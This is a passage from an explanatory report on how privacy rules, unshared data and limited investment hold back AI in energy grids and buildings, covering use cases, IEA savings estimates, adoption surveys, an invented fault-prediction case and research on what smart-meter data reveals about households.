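# Data privacy, data sharing and limited investment as obstacles to AI in energy systems and buildings, and the policy responses

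## How AI uses energy data, and who holds it

Artificial intelligence (AI) in energy systems is software that learns patterns from past measurements and uses them to predict or control how energy is produced, moved and used. Grid companies use it to forecast demand and look for failing equipment, and building managers use it to run heating and cooling. It needs large amounts of data, which electricity networks, energy suppliers and buildings produce. Adoption is still patchy. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), found that most successes so far have been individual cases and few have spread across a whole system. Companies and governments name privacy rules, unshared data and a shortage of money among the obstacles.

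According to Spencer and colleagues, many commercial AI products in the energy sector still use older forms of machine learning, and a model for a power grid or a factory is often small and learns from data specific to its task. Most of this software therefore has little in common with a chatbot, and computing power is seldom scarce. Good data on how a particular grid, turbine or building behaves is harder to get.

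### The companies involved

Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment, and several kinds of company share the work. Transmission system operators run the high-voltage, long-distance networks and balance supply and demand across them. Distribution system operators run the local, lower-voltage networks that reach homes and businesses. Suppliers buy electricity on wholesale markets, sell it to customers and bill them. Aggregators coordinate many small devices, such as water heaters, batteries and car chargers, and sell their combined response to grid operators or on electricity markets.

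A network company usually has a monopoly in its area, so a public authority, the regulator, approves what it may charge and which costs it may recover from customers. In parts of North America, a single utility owns power stations, runs the network and bills customers, so it holds the data from all three roles.

### Four uses of AI

Demand forecasts use past consumption, the weather forecast, the time of day and the calendar. Wind and solar forecasts use wind speed or sunlight at the site and the plant's past production. A system operator uses both kinds of forecast to decide how many power stations to keep running and how much reserve to hold. An operator that schedules too little generation must buy expensive power at short notice, while one that schedules too much pays for plants that nobody needs or orders wind farms to cut their output, which is called curtailment. The IEA's *Energy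 and AI* (April 2025) lists RTE in France and Elia in Belgium among the transmission operators that use AI to forecast imbalances in real time. Spencer and colleagues report that a forecasting model in Chile, up to 15% more accurate than earlier industry standards, has reduced the curtailment of wind power.

Congestion occurs when a line or transformer reaches its safe limit. The operator then can't send more power through it, even if cheap electricity is available on one side and customers need it on the other. The operator often has to pay one plant to produce less and another to produce more. Software that helps manage congestion uses the network's layout, power flows, voltages, weather and the forecasts just described. It can also estimate conditions at points without sensors. The operator uses the results to decide how much power each line may carry, which plants to redirect and where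 it needs a new line.

Dynamic line rating, a technique for relieving grid congestion, matters for the savings estimates below. Operators have traditionally given each line a fixed limit, but cold and wind cool the wire and let it carry more. Dynamic line rating adjusts the limit to current conditions. According to the IEA, lines can typically carry 20–30% more than their fixed rating for about 90% of the year. At other times the true limit may be lower than the fixed one, so the measurements also show when the fixed limit is unsafe. PPL Electric Utilities, an American company, saved USD 65 million in congestion costs in one year on a single line. The technique works without AI, but AI helps operators decide how best to use the extra capacity.

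Models that predict equipment failure learn a machine's normal readings and the readings that preceded past faults, then raise an alarm when new readings drift from normal. They use sensor data, maintenance records and images from drones or satellites. A gas-fired power station typically has more than 6,000 sensors, some of which record every few milliseconds. Companies use the predictions to decide which transformer, cable or turbine to inspect or replace first, instead of following a fixed calendar. American utilities already monitor about 22,000 circuit breakers and more than 10,000 transformers this way, according to figures from the software company C3.ai cited by Spencer and colleagues.

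In buildings, AI mostly controls heating, ventilation and air conditioning. The model uses indoor temperatures, signs of occupancy, weather forecasts and electricity prices to learn how fast a given building warms up and cools down, then chooses the temperature settings. A Swedish municipal property company with more than 600 schools uses nearly 10,000 sensors for this. The IEA reports that its system recalculates the settings every 15 minutes and has saved around 10% of electricity. At a manufacturer's regional headquarters in Singapore, a model used one year of records from the existing control system to identify savings of 23% in cooling energy, with no new hardware.

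The same controls can also shift consumption to another hour, which is called demand-side flexibility. Spencer and colleagues describe a platform that manages more than 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries. Together, the devices can provide 2 gigawatts (GW) of demand response, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

Grid operators have taken up these uses unevenly. In an IEA survey covering 13 countries, nearly 70% of operators used AI for maintenance and for planning how to run their equipment, 54% for planning grid development, and only 23% for real-time operation. The sample was small, and since all three percentages match whole-number fractions of 13, 23% probably means three operators. The ordering is still plausible, because an engineer has days to check a maintenance recommendation but perhaps only seconds to check an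 instruction to reroute power. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) reported in October that utilities were using AI to forecast demand and set maintenance priorities, but that inconsistent outputs, or outputs nobody can audit, were limiting wider use.

### What wide adoption could save

The most widely cited estimates of the benefits come from the IEA's Widespread Adoption Case. This scenario estimates what AI applications that already work somewhere would achieve by 2035 if they were scaled up to whole sectors. It makes some allowance for regions with poor digital infrastructure, but assumes that many existing barriers fall, such as limited data and the lack of common technical standards. It leaves out rebound effects, in which cheaper energy services lead people to use more of them. The IEA calls the scenario ambitious and warns against taking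 it for granted. The results are estimates of what removing the obstacles might be worth rather than forecasts.

The IEA's web summary *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* credits AI with up to 175 GW of extra transmission capacity on existing power lines. The full report attributes this capacity to dynamic line rating and gives a range of 115–175 GW, which would cost USD 35–52 billion to match with new lines. Since dynamic line rating does not require AI, 175 GW is better read as the upper estimate for sensors, changed operating rules and AI together.

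The IEA estimates that power plants could save up to USD 110 billion a year. Roughly USD 40 billion would come from cheaper operation and maintenance, another USD 40 billion from burning less fuel, and up to USD 35 billion from running plants four years longer. The IEA describes the reduction in operation and maintenance costs as "up to 10%", but its stated assumptions (5% off fixed costs, which are four-fifths of the total, and 10% off variable costs) average 6%. The longer lifetimes include 170 GW of coal-fired plants that would otherwise close, so the savings from running plants longer may not reduce emissions.

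Better management of heating and cooling in buildings could save an estimated 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, or slightly more, by 2035. That is about 5% of what heating and cooling would otherwise use, and roughly what Australia and New Zealand together generate in a year. The estimate counts only buildings with electric systems that software can already reach, or will be able to reach on current trends. If nearly all electric heating and cooling systems were connected to a network, the savings would approach 500 TWh a year.

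In 2026, Spencer and colleagues updated the estimate of potential savings across industry, transport and buildings to 13.5 exajoules (about 3,750 TWh) a year by 2035. This estimate also assumes that the barriers are removed. The savings would equal about 3% of today's total energy consumption, which is around 450 exajoules a year.

These estimates depend on different kinds of data, so they don't all face the same obstacles. Dynamic line rating needs weather and line measurements that network companies can gather themselves. The power-plant savings need sensor records that plant owners already have. Even in buildings, the IEA expects most of the savings to come from commercial properties in advanced economies and China. Household data matters more for the IEA's estimate of 400 GW of flexible demand from buildings, because much of that would have to come from heaters, air conditioners and car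 chargers in homes. Privacy law therefore probably affects only part of the estimated potential. Access to companies' own data and money for sensors and software affect far more of it.

### Three kinds of data and their holders

| Kind of data | What it contains | Who usually holds it | Who else wants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-meter data | Electricity or gas use, usually every 15, 30 or 60 minutes | Distribution operators, suppliers, or a national data hub | Aggregators, rival suppliers, researchers, AI developers |
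| Grid data | Network layout, equipment, power flows, voltages, congestion, outages | Transmission and distribution operators | Neighbouring operators, developers of wind farms or data centres, researchers, AI developers |
| Building-system data | Temperatures, occupancy, settings and faults of heating, cooling and ventilation | Owners, facility managers, equipment makers and software firms | Energy-service companies, aggregators, tenants, grid operators |

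A meter that records every half hour produces 17,520 readings a year, so a million homes produce about 17.5 billion. In many countries, the distribution operator collects the readings and passes each supplier those of its own customers. Elsewhere, a central data hub stores or routes them for the whole country. An aggregator that wants to know when a household could delay charging its car has to request this data. Many households have no such data, since smart meters make up an estimated 43% of electricity meters worldwide.

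Grid data seldom describes individuals, but it can show an attacker where an attack would do the most harm, and operators have legal duties to protect their control systems. Operators also need grid data from one another. A transmission operator sees the total flow into a town but may know little about the rooftop solar panels there, while the distribution operator has that local detail but lacks the wider view. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), has proposed that the two exchange grid data in a more uniform and secure way, according to its *Digital technologies power Europe's clean energy transition*.

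Building-system data is the most scattered of the three. A single office block may have a landlord, a management company, a dozen tenants and a control system whose manufacturer keeps the readings on its own servers. The data may be split among several of these parties, and the tenant who pays the electricity bill may not have any of it.

### Primary and secondary use

The rules for using energy data depend heavily on the purpose, whoever holds the data. Two terms for this recur in EU policy, including in the European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector*, published on 3 June 2026. The Roadmap covers connecting data centres to the grid, using digital tools and AI in the energy system, and exchanging energy data. It is a non-binding policy plan, as the legal publisher Conventus Law notes, but it announces legislation and funding that would change how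 European companies share data.

Primary use means using energy data for the service it was collected to provide, such as billing, switching supplier or running the grid. Secondary use means reusing that data for another purpose, such as research or training an AI model.

Suppose a household's meter records 0.4 kilowatt-hours between 18:00 and 18:30. The distribution operator collects the reading and sends it to the supplier, which adds 12 cents to the bill at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Billing is the primary use of this data.

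Months later a research team obtains the same reading, together with millions of others, to build a forecasting model. The model predicts the reading from the outdoor temperature, the hour, the day of the week and the household's earlier consumption. If it predicts 0.5 and the true value is 0.4, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the error. After many such corrections the model can predict evening demand on cold days that were not in its training data, and a grid operator can schedule power stations accordingly. Training the model is a secondary use of the reading, which was first used for billing. Using data in an AI model is not always secondary use, however. An operator that feeds today's readings into a finished model to run tonight's grid is still operating the grid, which the Commission counts as primary use.

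EU law already covers the primary use of energy data, though member states apply it differently. The Commission found no clear energy-specific rules for secondary use and has since proposed some for grid data. According to the European Parliament's *Electricity market*, the proposed rules are meant to provide a legal basis for reusing grid data in public-interest research, including work on AI.

Meter readings also differ in whether they can be linked to a person. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a reading of 0.4 kilowatt-hours on a named customer's bill. Pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, and someone can still link the codes back to people. The reading is pseudonymised if the operator replaces the customer's name with a code and keeps the list that matches the two. Anonymised data is data from which nobody can reasonably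 identify a person any longer. A single total for several thousand homes would normally count as anonymised, but it cannot be used to train a model on how any single household behaves.

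## Finding out which obstacle is holding AI back

An energy company that has not adopted AI can usually give several reasons. Its finance department mentions cost, its lawyers mention privacy and its engineers mention old equipment. These may all be real problems, but solving any one of them might not be enough for a project to go ahead. An obstacle is binding if removing it, with nothing else changed, would change the outcome.

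Suppose a company names the price of AI software as its obstacle but also has no usable records of past faults. A grant would pay for the software, but the missing records would still hold the company back, because the model would have nothing to learn from.

The most direct test is to remove one obstacle temporarily and see whether the project progresses. A company can bring in an outside specialist for two months, or give developers data they normally cannot see. Where such a trial is impossible, researchers can compare companies that are alike except for one obstacle, or follow the same companies before and after a law changes. Asking managers what holds them back is much cheaper but only collects their opinions.

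Removing obstacles one at a time can also mislead. If two obstacles are each enough to stop a project, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless. One way to avoid this is to remove every obstacle at one small site, then put each back in turn to see which stops the project again.

### What the surveys asked

Most of the evidence on obstacles comes from surveys, and their results disagree. The IEA's *World Energy Employment 2025* (2025) reports on an online survey of energy companies that ran from 10 April to 10 June 2025. It had 429 respondents from 56 countries, and over 60% of the responses came from companies with fewer than 250 employees. The survey asked for "the greatest barrier in adopting AI and digital technologies" in day-to-day operations. A lack of internal digital skills came first, followed by limited knowledge of what AI could be used for, concerns about data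 protection, and high costs. The absence of regulatory incentives came last among the named answers.

Spencer and colleagues repeated the result in 2026 as evidence that skills are the largest barrier to AI in energy, but the survey question covered all digital technology. The respondents also included mining companies and vehicle manufacturers, so the ranking may not hold for grid operators. The published answers don't include data that other organisations refuse to share, so that obstacle could not have come first. A World Economic Forum article cites the IEA's work for the claim that weak skills and limited data are "the binding constraints". The survey cannot support this claim because it did not test what happens when a company gains skills or data.

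The European Commission got a different ranking from the public consultation it opened in August 2025 for its Roadmap. Respondents identified three main barriers to smart and AI solutions in energy: limited access to high-quality data, a lack of interoperability (the ability of different systems to exchange and use data), and cybersecurity together with privacy. The Commission reports this in a footnote, without the number of respondents or the share that chose each answer. Anyone could reply, so the result reflects the views of those who chose to.

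Several trade associations responded to the consultation, and their answers largely followed their members' interests. ENTSO-E (2025), which represents Europe's transmission system operators, asked for a mandatory system for exchanging energy data, with long-term funding. WindEurope (2025), the wind industry's association, asked for financial incentives, harmonised rules and clearer guidance on AI risks. Both may be right, but a consultation with more wind companies and fewer grid operators could have produced a different ranking of the obstacles.

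S&P Global (2026), a data and research company, published a third set of results in March 2026. It surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and at oil and gas companies, but its article doesn't say how many. The technical problems they named most often were connecting systems, data quality and data access. A lack of skills was unlikely to rank first because the list was of technical problems.

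S&P Global also asked how these problems had affected projects, which comes closer to showing which obstacles hold AI back. Among companies that reported trouble with data access, 15% said it had halted an AI initiative or made it fail, and another 54% said it had materially affected the timing, scope or performance of their projects. The remaining 31% reported neither effect, so data access probably did not hold them back much. The article does not give the share of all companies that had data-access problems, so readers cannot calculate from it how many energy companies have lost a project this way.

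In a fourth survey, by the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC and Microsoft, cybersecurity ranked first. Power Technology reports that 49% of respondents named it as a concern, moving it ahead of cost. According to ADNOC, 39% called the shortage of talent a major barrier. The leading obstacle therefore changed with the respondents and the answers they could choose from, so any single ranking is weak evidence for a policy.

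### How far adoption has got

The share of EU enterprises with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, summarised in TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Figures for energy alone are harder to extract. Eurostat publishes data by industry, but one of its categories, listed in DBnomics' *Artificial intelligence by NACE Rev. 2 activity* (2025), combines electricity and gas with manufacturing, water and waste, so factories would dominate the average. The Commission plans to agree indicators with member states for tracking AI adoption in the energy system.

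Private surveys cover energy directly, but their results differ widely. In KPMG's *Intelligent energy* (2025), 56% of energy companies had been piloting AI, but only 13% had a central team of AI experts. S&P Global's respondents reported much more advanced adoption, with 35% of their companies having fully integrated generative AI (software that produces text or images) and 23% having fully integrated pattern recognition, which is closer to the forecasting and fault detection that grids need. About three-quarters of utilities reported work on AI for predictive maintenance and demand forecasts.

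The figures for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, differ even more. The National's *About 20% of energy companies using agentic AI, Adnoc-Microsoft report finds* (2025) reports that about 20% of energy companies in the ADNOC survey used them. Five months later, S&P Global found that 27% had integrated agents across the organisation and a further 33% used them in some departments or projects. Some of the gap may be real growth, since AI use across all EU enterprises rose by almost half between 2024 and 2025, but growth is unlikely to explain a jump from 20% to 60%.

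Differences in who was surveyed and what counted as AI use probably explain more. Most of the IEA's respondents were small firms, which use less AI across the EU. S&P Global surveyed IT and business staff about AI, and people whose companies have no AI projects have less reason to answer such a survey. It also counted general office uses, most commonly summarising documents (78% of companies). A utility can use AI to summarise documents without using it to run its network. Spencer and colleagues judged how far AI had spread across whole energy systems, while S&P Global measured whether companies used it at all, so both descriptions can be true of the same company.

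Many of the projects in S&P Global's survey also failed. Of the initiatives begun in the previous 12 months, 37% were operating and delivering value. Companies had terminated 34%, including 9% that they switched off after deployment, compared with 26% terminated across all industries. The remaining 29% were presumably still under way. Companies expected fewer than half of their projects to pay back within a year. Utilities and oil and gas companies like these seem to have more trouble keeping AI projects going than starting them.

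Statistics on AI use in buildings are even weaker. Eurostat counts enterprises, so it includes a landlord that drafts letters with a chatbot but may miss a school whose contractor runs the heating with AI. The closest substitute is the share of equipment that software can access, which shows where AI could work but not whether it is used. Spencer and colleagues track this share for heating and cooling systems, separately for homes and other buildings, and judge the coverage insufficient.

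### The case for each obstacle

Privacy concerns may hold AI back more than surveys can show, because a project that a company's lawyers rule out before it begins is never counted among the terminated ones. Data protection also ranked above cost in the IEA survey. But the same general data protection law applies throughout the EU, yet 42% of enterprises in Denmark use AI and only 9% in Cyprus, with Greece and Bulgaria lower still, according to TIM's summary and to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). National authorities apply the law differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. A better test would compare projects within one company. If those that use turbine readings stall as often as those that use household readings, privacy is not what stops them.

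Unshared data may be holding AI back because many useful models need information from several organisations. The Commission says that energy companies and grid operators often hesitate to release detailed data for research or AI training, so developers work with small or artificial datasets. Companies that offer smart car charging often have to rebuild their software and renegotiate access to data in each country. The IEA estimates that open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. If a lack of shared data is the obstacle, projects that run on a company's own data should do clearly better than projects that need someone else's. The high use of AI for maintenance, which relies mainly on operators' own records, fits that prediction. But use could also be high simply because maintenance is a safer place to try AI, so a convincing comparison would need projects with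 similar risks.

A company's own data can be just as hard to reach. Spencer and colleagues describe records of outages and equipment scattered across old computer systems and separate departments. Laws that make companies share data with one another would not fix this.

A shortage of money could explain several of the other answers, since money can buy sensors, pay people to clean up records and attract specialists with higher salaries. In the United States and Canada, the IEA found that entry-level pay in four computing jobs was on average 30% higher in the technology sector than in energy companies. A company that reports a shortage of skills may therefore lack the money for higher salaries. Yet 64% of S&P Global's respondents said that AI took more than 10% of their IT budgets, and companies in the survey still abandoned a third of their projects. Because AI budgets rarely cover new sensors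 or meters, this is stronger evidence against a shortage of money for software than against a shortage of money in general. Comparing companies that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one would show how much difference money makes.

The IEA provides the best evidence for a skills shortage, drawing on LinkedIn profiles from nine countries rather than only on what managers say. It found that between 2018 and 2024, the concentration of people with AI skills was on average 40% lower in utilities, oil, gas and mining than in sectors such as finance, education and technology. It counted anyone who listed at least two AI skills or had held an AI job. Engineers who build forecasting models may not describe their skills or jobs as AI, so the true gap could be smaller. Outside consultants are an imperfect substitute, because specialised AI companies often know little about energy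 markets and regulation.

More than 60% of energy companies are hiring AI specialists to close their skills gap, according to KPMG findings reported in Saur Energy's *Energy sector trails peers in AI prioritisation but adoption set to accelerate*. S&P Global found that companies with dedicated AI roles and a documented strategy got better returns, but this may be partly because successful companies can afford more specialists. A company can test whether skills are the obstacle by giving an outside team the same data and budget as its own staff. If the outside team also fails, skills were not the only problem. The EU could learn something similar from its EUR 10 million programme for digital and AI skills at distribution operators if it also tracked operators that received no support.

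Old equipment limits AI because a model cannot learn from measurements that nobody takes. Only 10–15% of the world's gas meters are smart, a much smaller share than for electricity. In the EU, about 60% of electricity customers had smart meters in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Fifteen member states were above 80%, while some had not begun a large-scale rollout. For buildings, the IEA estimates that connecting almost all electric heating and cooling would raise the potential savings by up to two-thirds, which gives a rough measure of the obstacle.

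The Commission's proposal would make the effect of smart meters easier to measure. It would require them for at least 50% of customers in every member state by 2030 and 75% by 2033, with more time for countries that start below 30%. Researchers could then check whether services such as automated car charging spread soon after installation. If these services remain rare in the fifteen countries that already have the meters, something other than a lack of meters must be holding them back there.

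Regulation can discourage AI without forbidding it. The Commission says that regulatory and planning practices favour ordinary grid expansion over smart technology, partly because of how network companies earn money. Grid operators also have security duties that restrict where they can install AI. The law is also uncertain, because the EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, and in June 2026 the Commission was still promising guidance on which systems those are.

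The IEA's respondents ranked missing regulatory incentives low, but most of them worked for small companies, while the rules on network income apply to grid monopolies. S&P Global's findings are stronger evidence against regulation as a general obstacle. About a quarter of the AI projects that energy companies funded in the previous year were meant to act without any human intervention, though some of these were in oil and gas, where a mistake doesn't cause a city-wide blackout. Comparing network companies with power-plant owners in the same country would help show whether regulation is the obstacle, since plant owners mostly sell in competitive markets but face similar labour markets and privacy laws. The Commission also wants member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. If a project succeeded there but stalled outside, that would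 suggest regulation was holding it back.

### When obstacles act together

These explanations compete only if the obstacles are separate, and Park's *Addressing Challenges for the Effective Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review in the journal *Sustainability*, argues that they are not. Park searched Google Scholar for publications from 2018 to 2024, selected 29 core articles from the 211 records he found, and then found 55 more publications through the articles' references and later works that cited them. He sorted the problems described in these publications into 17 topics in four groups: technical, economic and environmental, operational and strategic, and labour and social.

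Park's main claim is that one problem often causes or worsens another. Poor data leads to bad predictions, which cost money and make operators distrust the software. Old equipment needs expensive upgrades before it can supply data to a model, so a technical problem becomes a financial one. He concludes that fixing problems in isolation will not be enough.

The mechanisms are plausible, but Park collected them from other people's work and did not measure how strong they are. He screened the articles alone, which he acknowledges as a limitation. His search also required the word "challenges", "risk" or "problems" in the title, so it favoured publications about difficulties and could miss studies of projects that went well. The review is a useful list of possible links between obstacles, but it cannot show which of them matter most.

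The benefit of a policy that removes one obstacle depends heavily on whether obstacles cluster in the same companies. Suppose an AI project needs lawful use of data, access to it, money, skilled staff and working equipment, and that 80% of companies have each one. If the gaps are spread at random, about 33% of companies have all five, and removing one obstacle everywhere raises this to 41%. If the same 20% of companies lack everything, 80% can already go ahead, and removing one obstacle does not increase that number. Asking each company for its greatest barrier, as the IEA did, cannot distinguish these situations. A survey would have to record every obstacle each company faces.

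### An invented example: a stalled fault-prediction project

In an invented example, a distribution operator has 10,000 local transformers, about 100 of which fail each year. Its crews can inspect 500 a year, and they now start with the oldest. The 500 oldest included 20 of last year's 100 failures, while a random 500 would have included about 5. The operator trained a model on records from the nine years before that to choose the 500 instead, and the model's list included 22 of the failures. Managers had wanted at least 40, so they paused the project.

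When the project leader asked what had gone wrong, staff named all six obstacles above. She removed them one at a time, restoring each before removing the next.

| Obstacle removed | What the operator did | Failures on the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ran the original pilot | 22 of 100 |
| Privacy | Obtained customers' agreement to use household readings in one district | 6 of 25, the same as without the readings |
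| Data held by others | Borrowed a neighbouring operator's fault records | 26 of 100 |
| Money | Doubled the budget, which the team spent on computing power | 22 of 100 |
| Skills | Gave an outside specialist six weeks with the same data | 25 of 100 |
| Old equipment | Checked only transformers that already had modern sensors | 5 of 20 |
| Regulation | Got the regulator's written approval for inspection plans based on the model | 22 of 100 |

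None of the changes came close to 40, and a difference of three or four failures could be chance. But the specialist noticed that, until last year, repair crews had filed faults by street address, while the planning department listed transformers by number. About 40% of the earlier failures had therefore never been recorded against the right transformer, so the model had learned to treat those transformers as healthy.

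Two engineers spent eight weeks matching the addresses to the numbers, at a cost of EUR 40,000, which the original budget could cover. The retrained model's list included 43 of last year's failures, and the managers restarted the project. The obstacle holding the project back was data that two departments of the same company had not shared with each other, so a law on data exchange between operators would not have helped. The larger budget had not helped either, because the team didn't know what it needed to buy.

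The specialist then spent another six weeks on the corrected records and raised the result from 43 to 52. Six weeks of work before the correction had raised it by only three. If the operator had judged specialists by the first attempt, it would probably have decided not to hire any.

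## Working out what meter data reveals and which privacy law applies

Privacy law restricts an AI project only when its data relates to people, and how strictly it applies depends partly on what the data could reveal. Researchers have measured how much smart-meter data reveals about life in a home and how easily someone can trace it to a household. Both depend mostly on how often the meter records and how long a period the shared data covers.

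### How software finds appliances in a load curve

A load curve is the record of a home's total electricity use over time. Load disaggregation, also called non-intrusive load monitoring, splits that total into the amount each appliance uses. The American engineer George Hart developed it in the 1980s so that utilities could study appliance use without fitting a sensor to every device.

Hart's *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* describes a monitor at the electricity meter that detects sudden steps in total power use. In one example, a refrigerator draws 250 watts of ordinary power and 200 units of reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and a motor without doing useful work. When both rise by those amounts, the refrigerator has probably switched on, and an equal drop marks when it switches off. The software groups steps of similar size and pairs each rise with a matching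 fall to produce a list of unnamed appliances with their running times.

The timing of power changes helps identify appliances. An oven and a hob burner may draw similar power, but an oven's thermostat switches it on and off over minutes, while a burner cycles within seconds. Light dimmers are harder to detect because their power can change gradually rather than in steps.

*Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows* (Hart, 1989) reported tests of a prototype in three homes. The prototype caught 75–90% of the moments when the appliances it had identified switched on or off. Its data also showed that one occupant regularly showered at noon. In another home, Hart could tell when someone had made the bed, because it was a heated water bed that needed less power under its blankets. He warned that police could use the technique to watch suspects, and that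 burglars could use it to choose a time when nobody was home. This early prototype measured the electricity supply in much more detail than a utility's half-hourly readings do.

Most current methods replace Hart's rules with neural networks trained on data from homes where researchers have measured both the total electricity use and the use of each appliance. After training, the network needs only the total.

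### What the recording interval hides

A 3 kW kettle that runs for 3 minutes uses 0.15 kWh. In one-second data it stands out as 180 readings in a row that are 3 kW higher than those around them. A half-hourly meter adds the 0.15 kWh to everything else the home uses in those 30 minutes, which raises the average by only 0.3 kW. A 1.8 kW hairdryer running for 5 minutes adds the same amount, and so does a 300 W computer left on for the whole half hour.

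An electric car that charges at 7 kW for three hours is much easier to detect. The table compares the two, assuming each starts at the beginning of an interval.

| Recording interval | Kettle: 3 kW for 3 minutes | Car charger: 7 kW for 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 180 readings, each 3 kW higher | 10,800 readings, each 7 kW higher |
| 1 minute | 3 readings, each 3 kW higher | 180 readings, each 7 kW higher |
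| 15 minutes | 1 reading, 0.6 kW higher | 12 readings, each 7 kW higher |
| 30 minutes | 1 reading, 0.3 kW higher | 6 readings, each 7 kW higher |
| 1 hour | 1 reading, 0.15 kW higher | 3 readings, each 7 kW higher |

In *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*, Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) measured this effect by testing 11 detection methods on data from France, Ireland and the United Kingdom. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with guessing earning about 0.5 or less. With half-hourly data, the methods averaged about 0.45 at telling whether a home had used its kettle that day, which is no better than guessing. One-minute data raised the best method's score by 0.2.

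Half-hourly meter data was enough to detect some larger appliances. The best methods scored 0.84 at telling whether a French home had an electric water heater and 0.73 for an electric car, although the car result came from only 140 load curves.

Two years later, Petralia, Boniol and colleagues (2025), in *Few Labels are all you need*, used half-hourly data from 24 French homes to detect when a car was charging, keeping four of the homes for testing. Their method reached an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real events that the method finds. Four homes are a very small test, but the method is cheap to train because it needs only a yes-or-no label for each stretch of about ten and a half days. Standard methods need a label for every reading, and collecting those in a few dozen homes costs several hundred thousand euros.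 Cheaper training helps suppliers offer energy advice, but it would equally help someone misuse the data.

The newest result, from September 2026, uses finer data, with readings taken every 1 to 60 seconds. In *Ask for Any Appliance*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained one model to find whichever appliance the user names in plain text. Its F1 score for detecting appliance use averaged 0.556 across three test datasets, but was 0.32 in the one dataset where all the test homes were new to the model. It also overestimated the appliances' energy use by a factor of about 2.5. The model takes up 15 megabytes and answers in under 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so accuracy in unfamiliar homes is still an obstacle to using it, but computing power is not.

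Utilities seldom collect data this detailed, but other companies may. *BMI* (2020), which proposes a way to detect fuel poverty from meter readings, reports that an inexpensive device can read a British smart meter every 10 seconds. Readings that frequent reveal the use of ovens, kettles and microwaves. A company that runs an energy app may therefore know more about a home than the home's energy supplier does.

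### Occupancy and household traits

Someone with a home's meter data can tell when people are there without identifying any appliance. An empty home mostly runs its refrigerator and devices on standby, so its electricity use is low and steady. Use rises and varies more when people cook, wash or watch television.

Kleiminger, Beckel and colleagues (2013), in *Occupancy Detection from Electricity Consumption Data*, tested whether electricity use reveals if anyone is home, using data from five Swiss households over about eight months. With one-second measurements, standard methods were right more than 80% of the time. In 2015 the group reported accuracies of 83–94% using more features of the load curve. These results are old, and the sample was tiny. The percentages also overstate what the meter adds, because always guessing "occupied" would score well in a home where someone is usually in.

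*BMI* repeats an earlier finding that half-hourly data can show occupancy but gives no reliable information about appliances. The claim about occupancy is plausible, since a working day or a holiday lasts much longer than half an hour, but the one about appliances is too broad, given the French results for water heaters and electric cars.

Half-hourly data can also reveal more lasting facts about a household. *Revealing Household Characteristics from Smart Meter Data* (Beckel et al., 2014) used a year and a half of readings from 4,232 Irish homes to predict characteristics such as employment and the number of residents. The predictions were more than 70% accurate for many characteristics and more than 80% for some. *Between Energy Efficiency and Privacy* (Ochoa Jiménez) calls such inferences highly accurate, but 70% accuracy means that 30% of households are mislabelled. A landlord or lender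 who relied on these predictions could harm people with correct predictions as well as incorrect ones.

### Tracing a load curve to a household

A load curve reveals much less if the recipient doesn't know whose it is, so companies often pseudonymise meter data before sharing it. To re-identify a household, someone needs outside information about it, such as a bill, and a way to match that information to the coded record.

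Matching is possible because few households use electricity in exactly the same way. In *Unique in the Smart Grid*, Voyez, Allard and colleagues (2022) counted the French homes with a sequence of readings that no other home shared, using half-hourly data on about 2.5 million homes from Enedis, the national distribution operator. Hardly any single reading was unique, but five consecutive readings, covering two and a half hours, were unique for more than 90% of homes.

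Rounding the readings helped only when it was very coarse. After rounding to the nearest 100 watts, about 40% of homes were still unique over seven readings. Rounding to the nearest kilowatt cut this to about 0.5%, or 12,500 homes, but it also destroyed most of the information because most readings were between 500 and 1,500 watts.

Voyez and colleagues measured uniqueness and did not re-identify anyone. An attacker would need several accurate readings from a known home for the same hours. Few people have these apart from the residents, their supplier and an app company. Monthly totals are easier to obtain because they appear on bills, and earlier researchers matched such totals to coded records almost perfectly.

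Some companies therefore give each household a new code every week, so no single record covers a whole month. Early attempts to link a household's records across a change of code used between 26 and 2,000 households, and the success rate fell as the number of households grew. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust to Deep Learning* (Cretu, Rusu and de Montjoye, 2024) reports a much larger test on hourly data from EDF's British customers.

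Their neural network condensed each household's 168 hourly readings for a week into 32 numbers. The researchers trained it to produce similar numbers for two weeks from the same household and different numbers for different households. To find a household after its code had changed, they took its numbers for one week and looked for the closest match among the numbers for the other week.

Among 5,139 households, the closest match was correct 54.5% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the best earlier method and 0.02% for a random guess. Adding gas readings raised the success rate to 73.4%. The attack worked almost as well (52.2%) on households that were not in the network's training data, so an attacker does not need a long record of the target. Among about 67,000 households, the success rate fell to 29.2%.

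To use a monthly bill, an attacker has to link four weeks of meter data, which takes three correct matches in a row. Cretu and colleagues put the chance of this at about 16%, well above the 5% risk limit of a United Nations platform for sharing humanitarian data. The same calculation gives about 40% with gas readings, but only 2.5% among 67,000 households using electricity alone. These figures are probably too low because they treat the three matches as independent, whereas a household with unusual habits is easier to find every week.

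Someone can also identify a household by matching its meter data to events that neighbours can see. For example, a home's load curve changes at about the time solar panels appear on its roof. *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026), which contains 15-minute readings, therefore excludes each such home's data for the year of installation.

### How risky half-hourly data is

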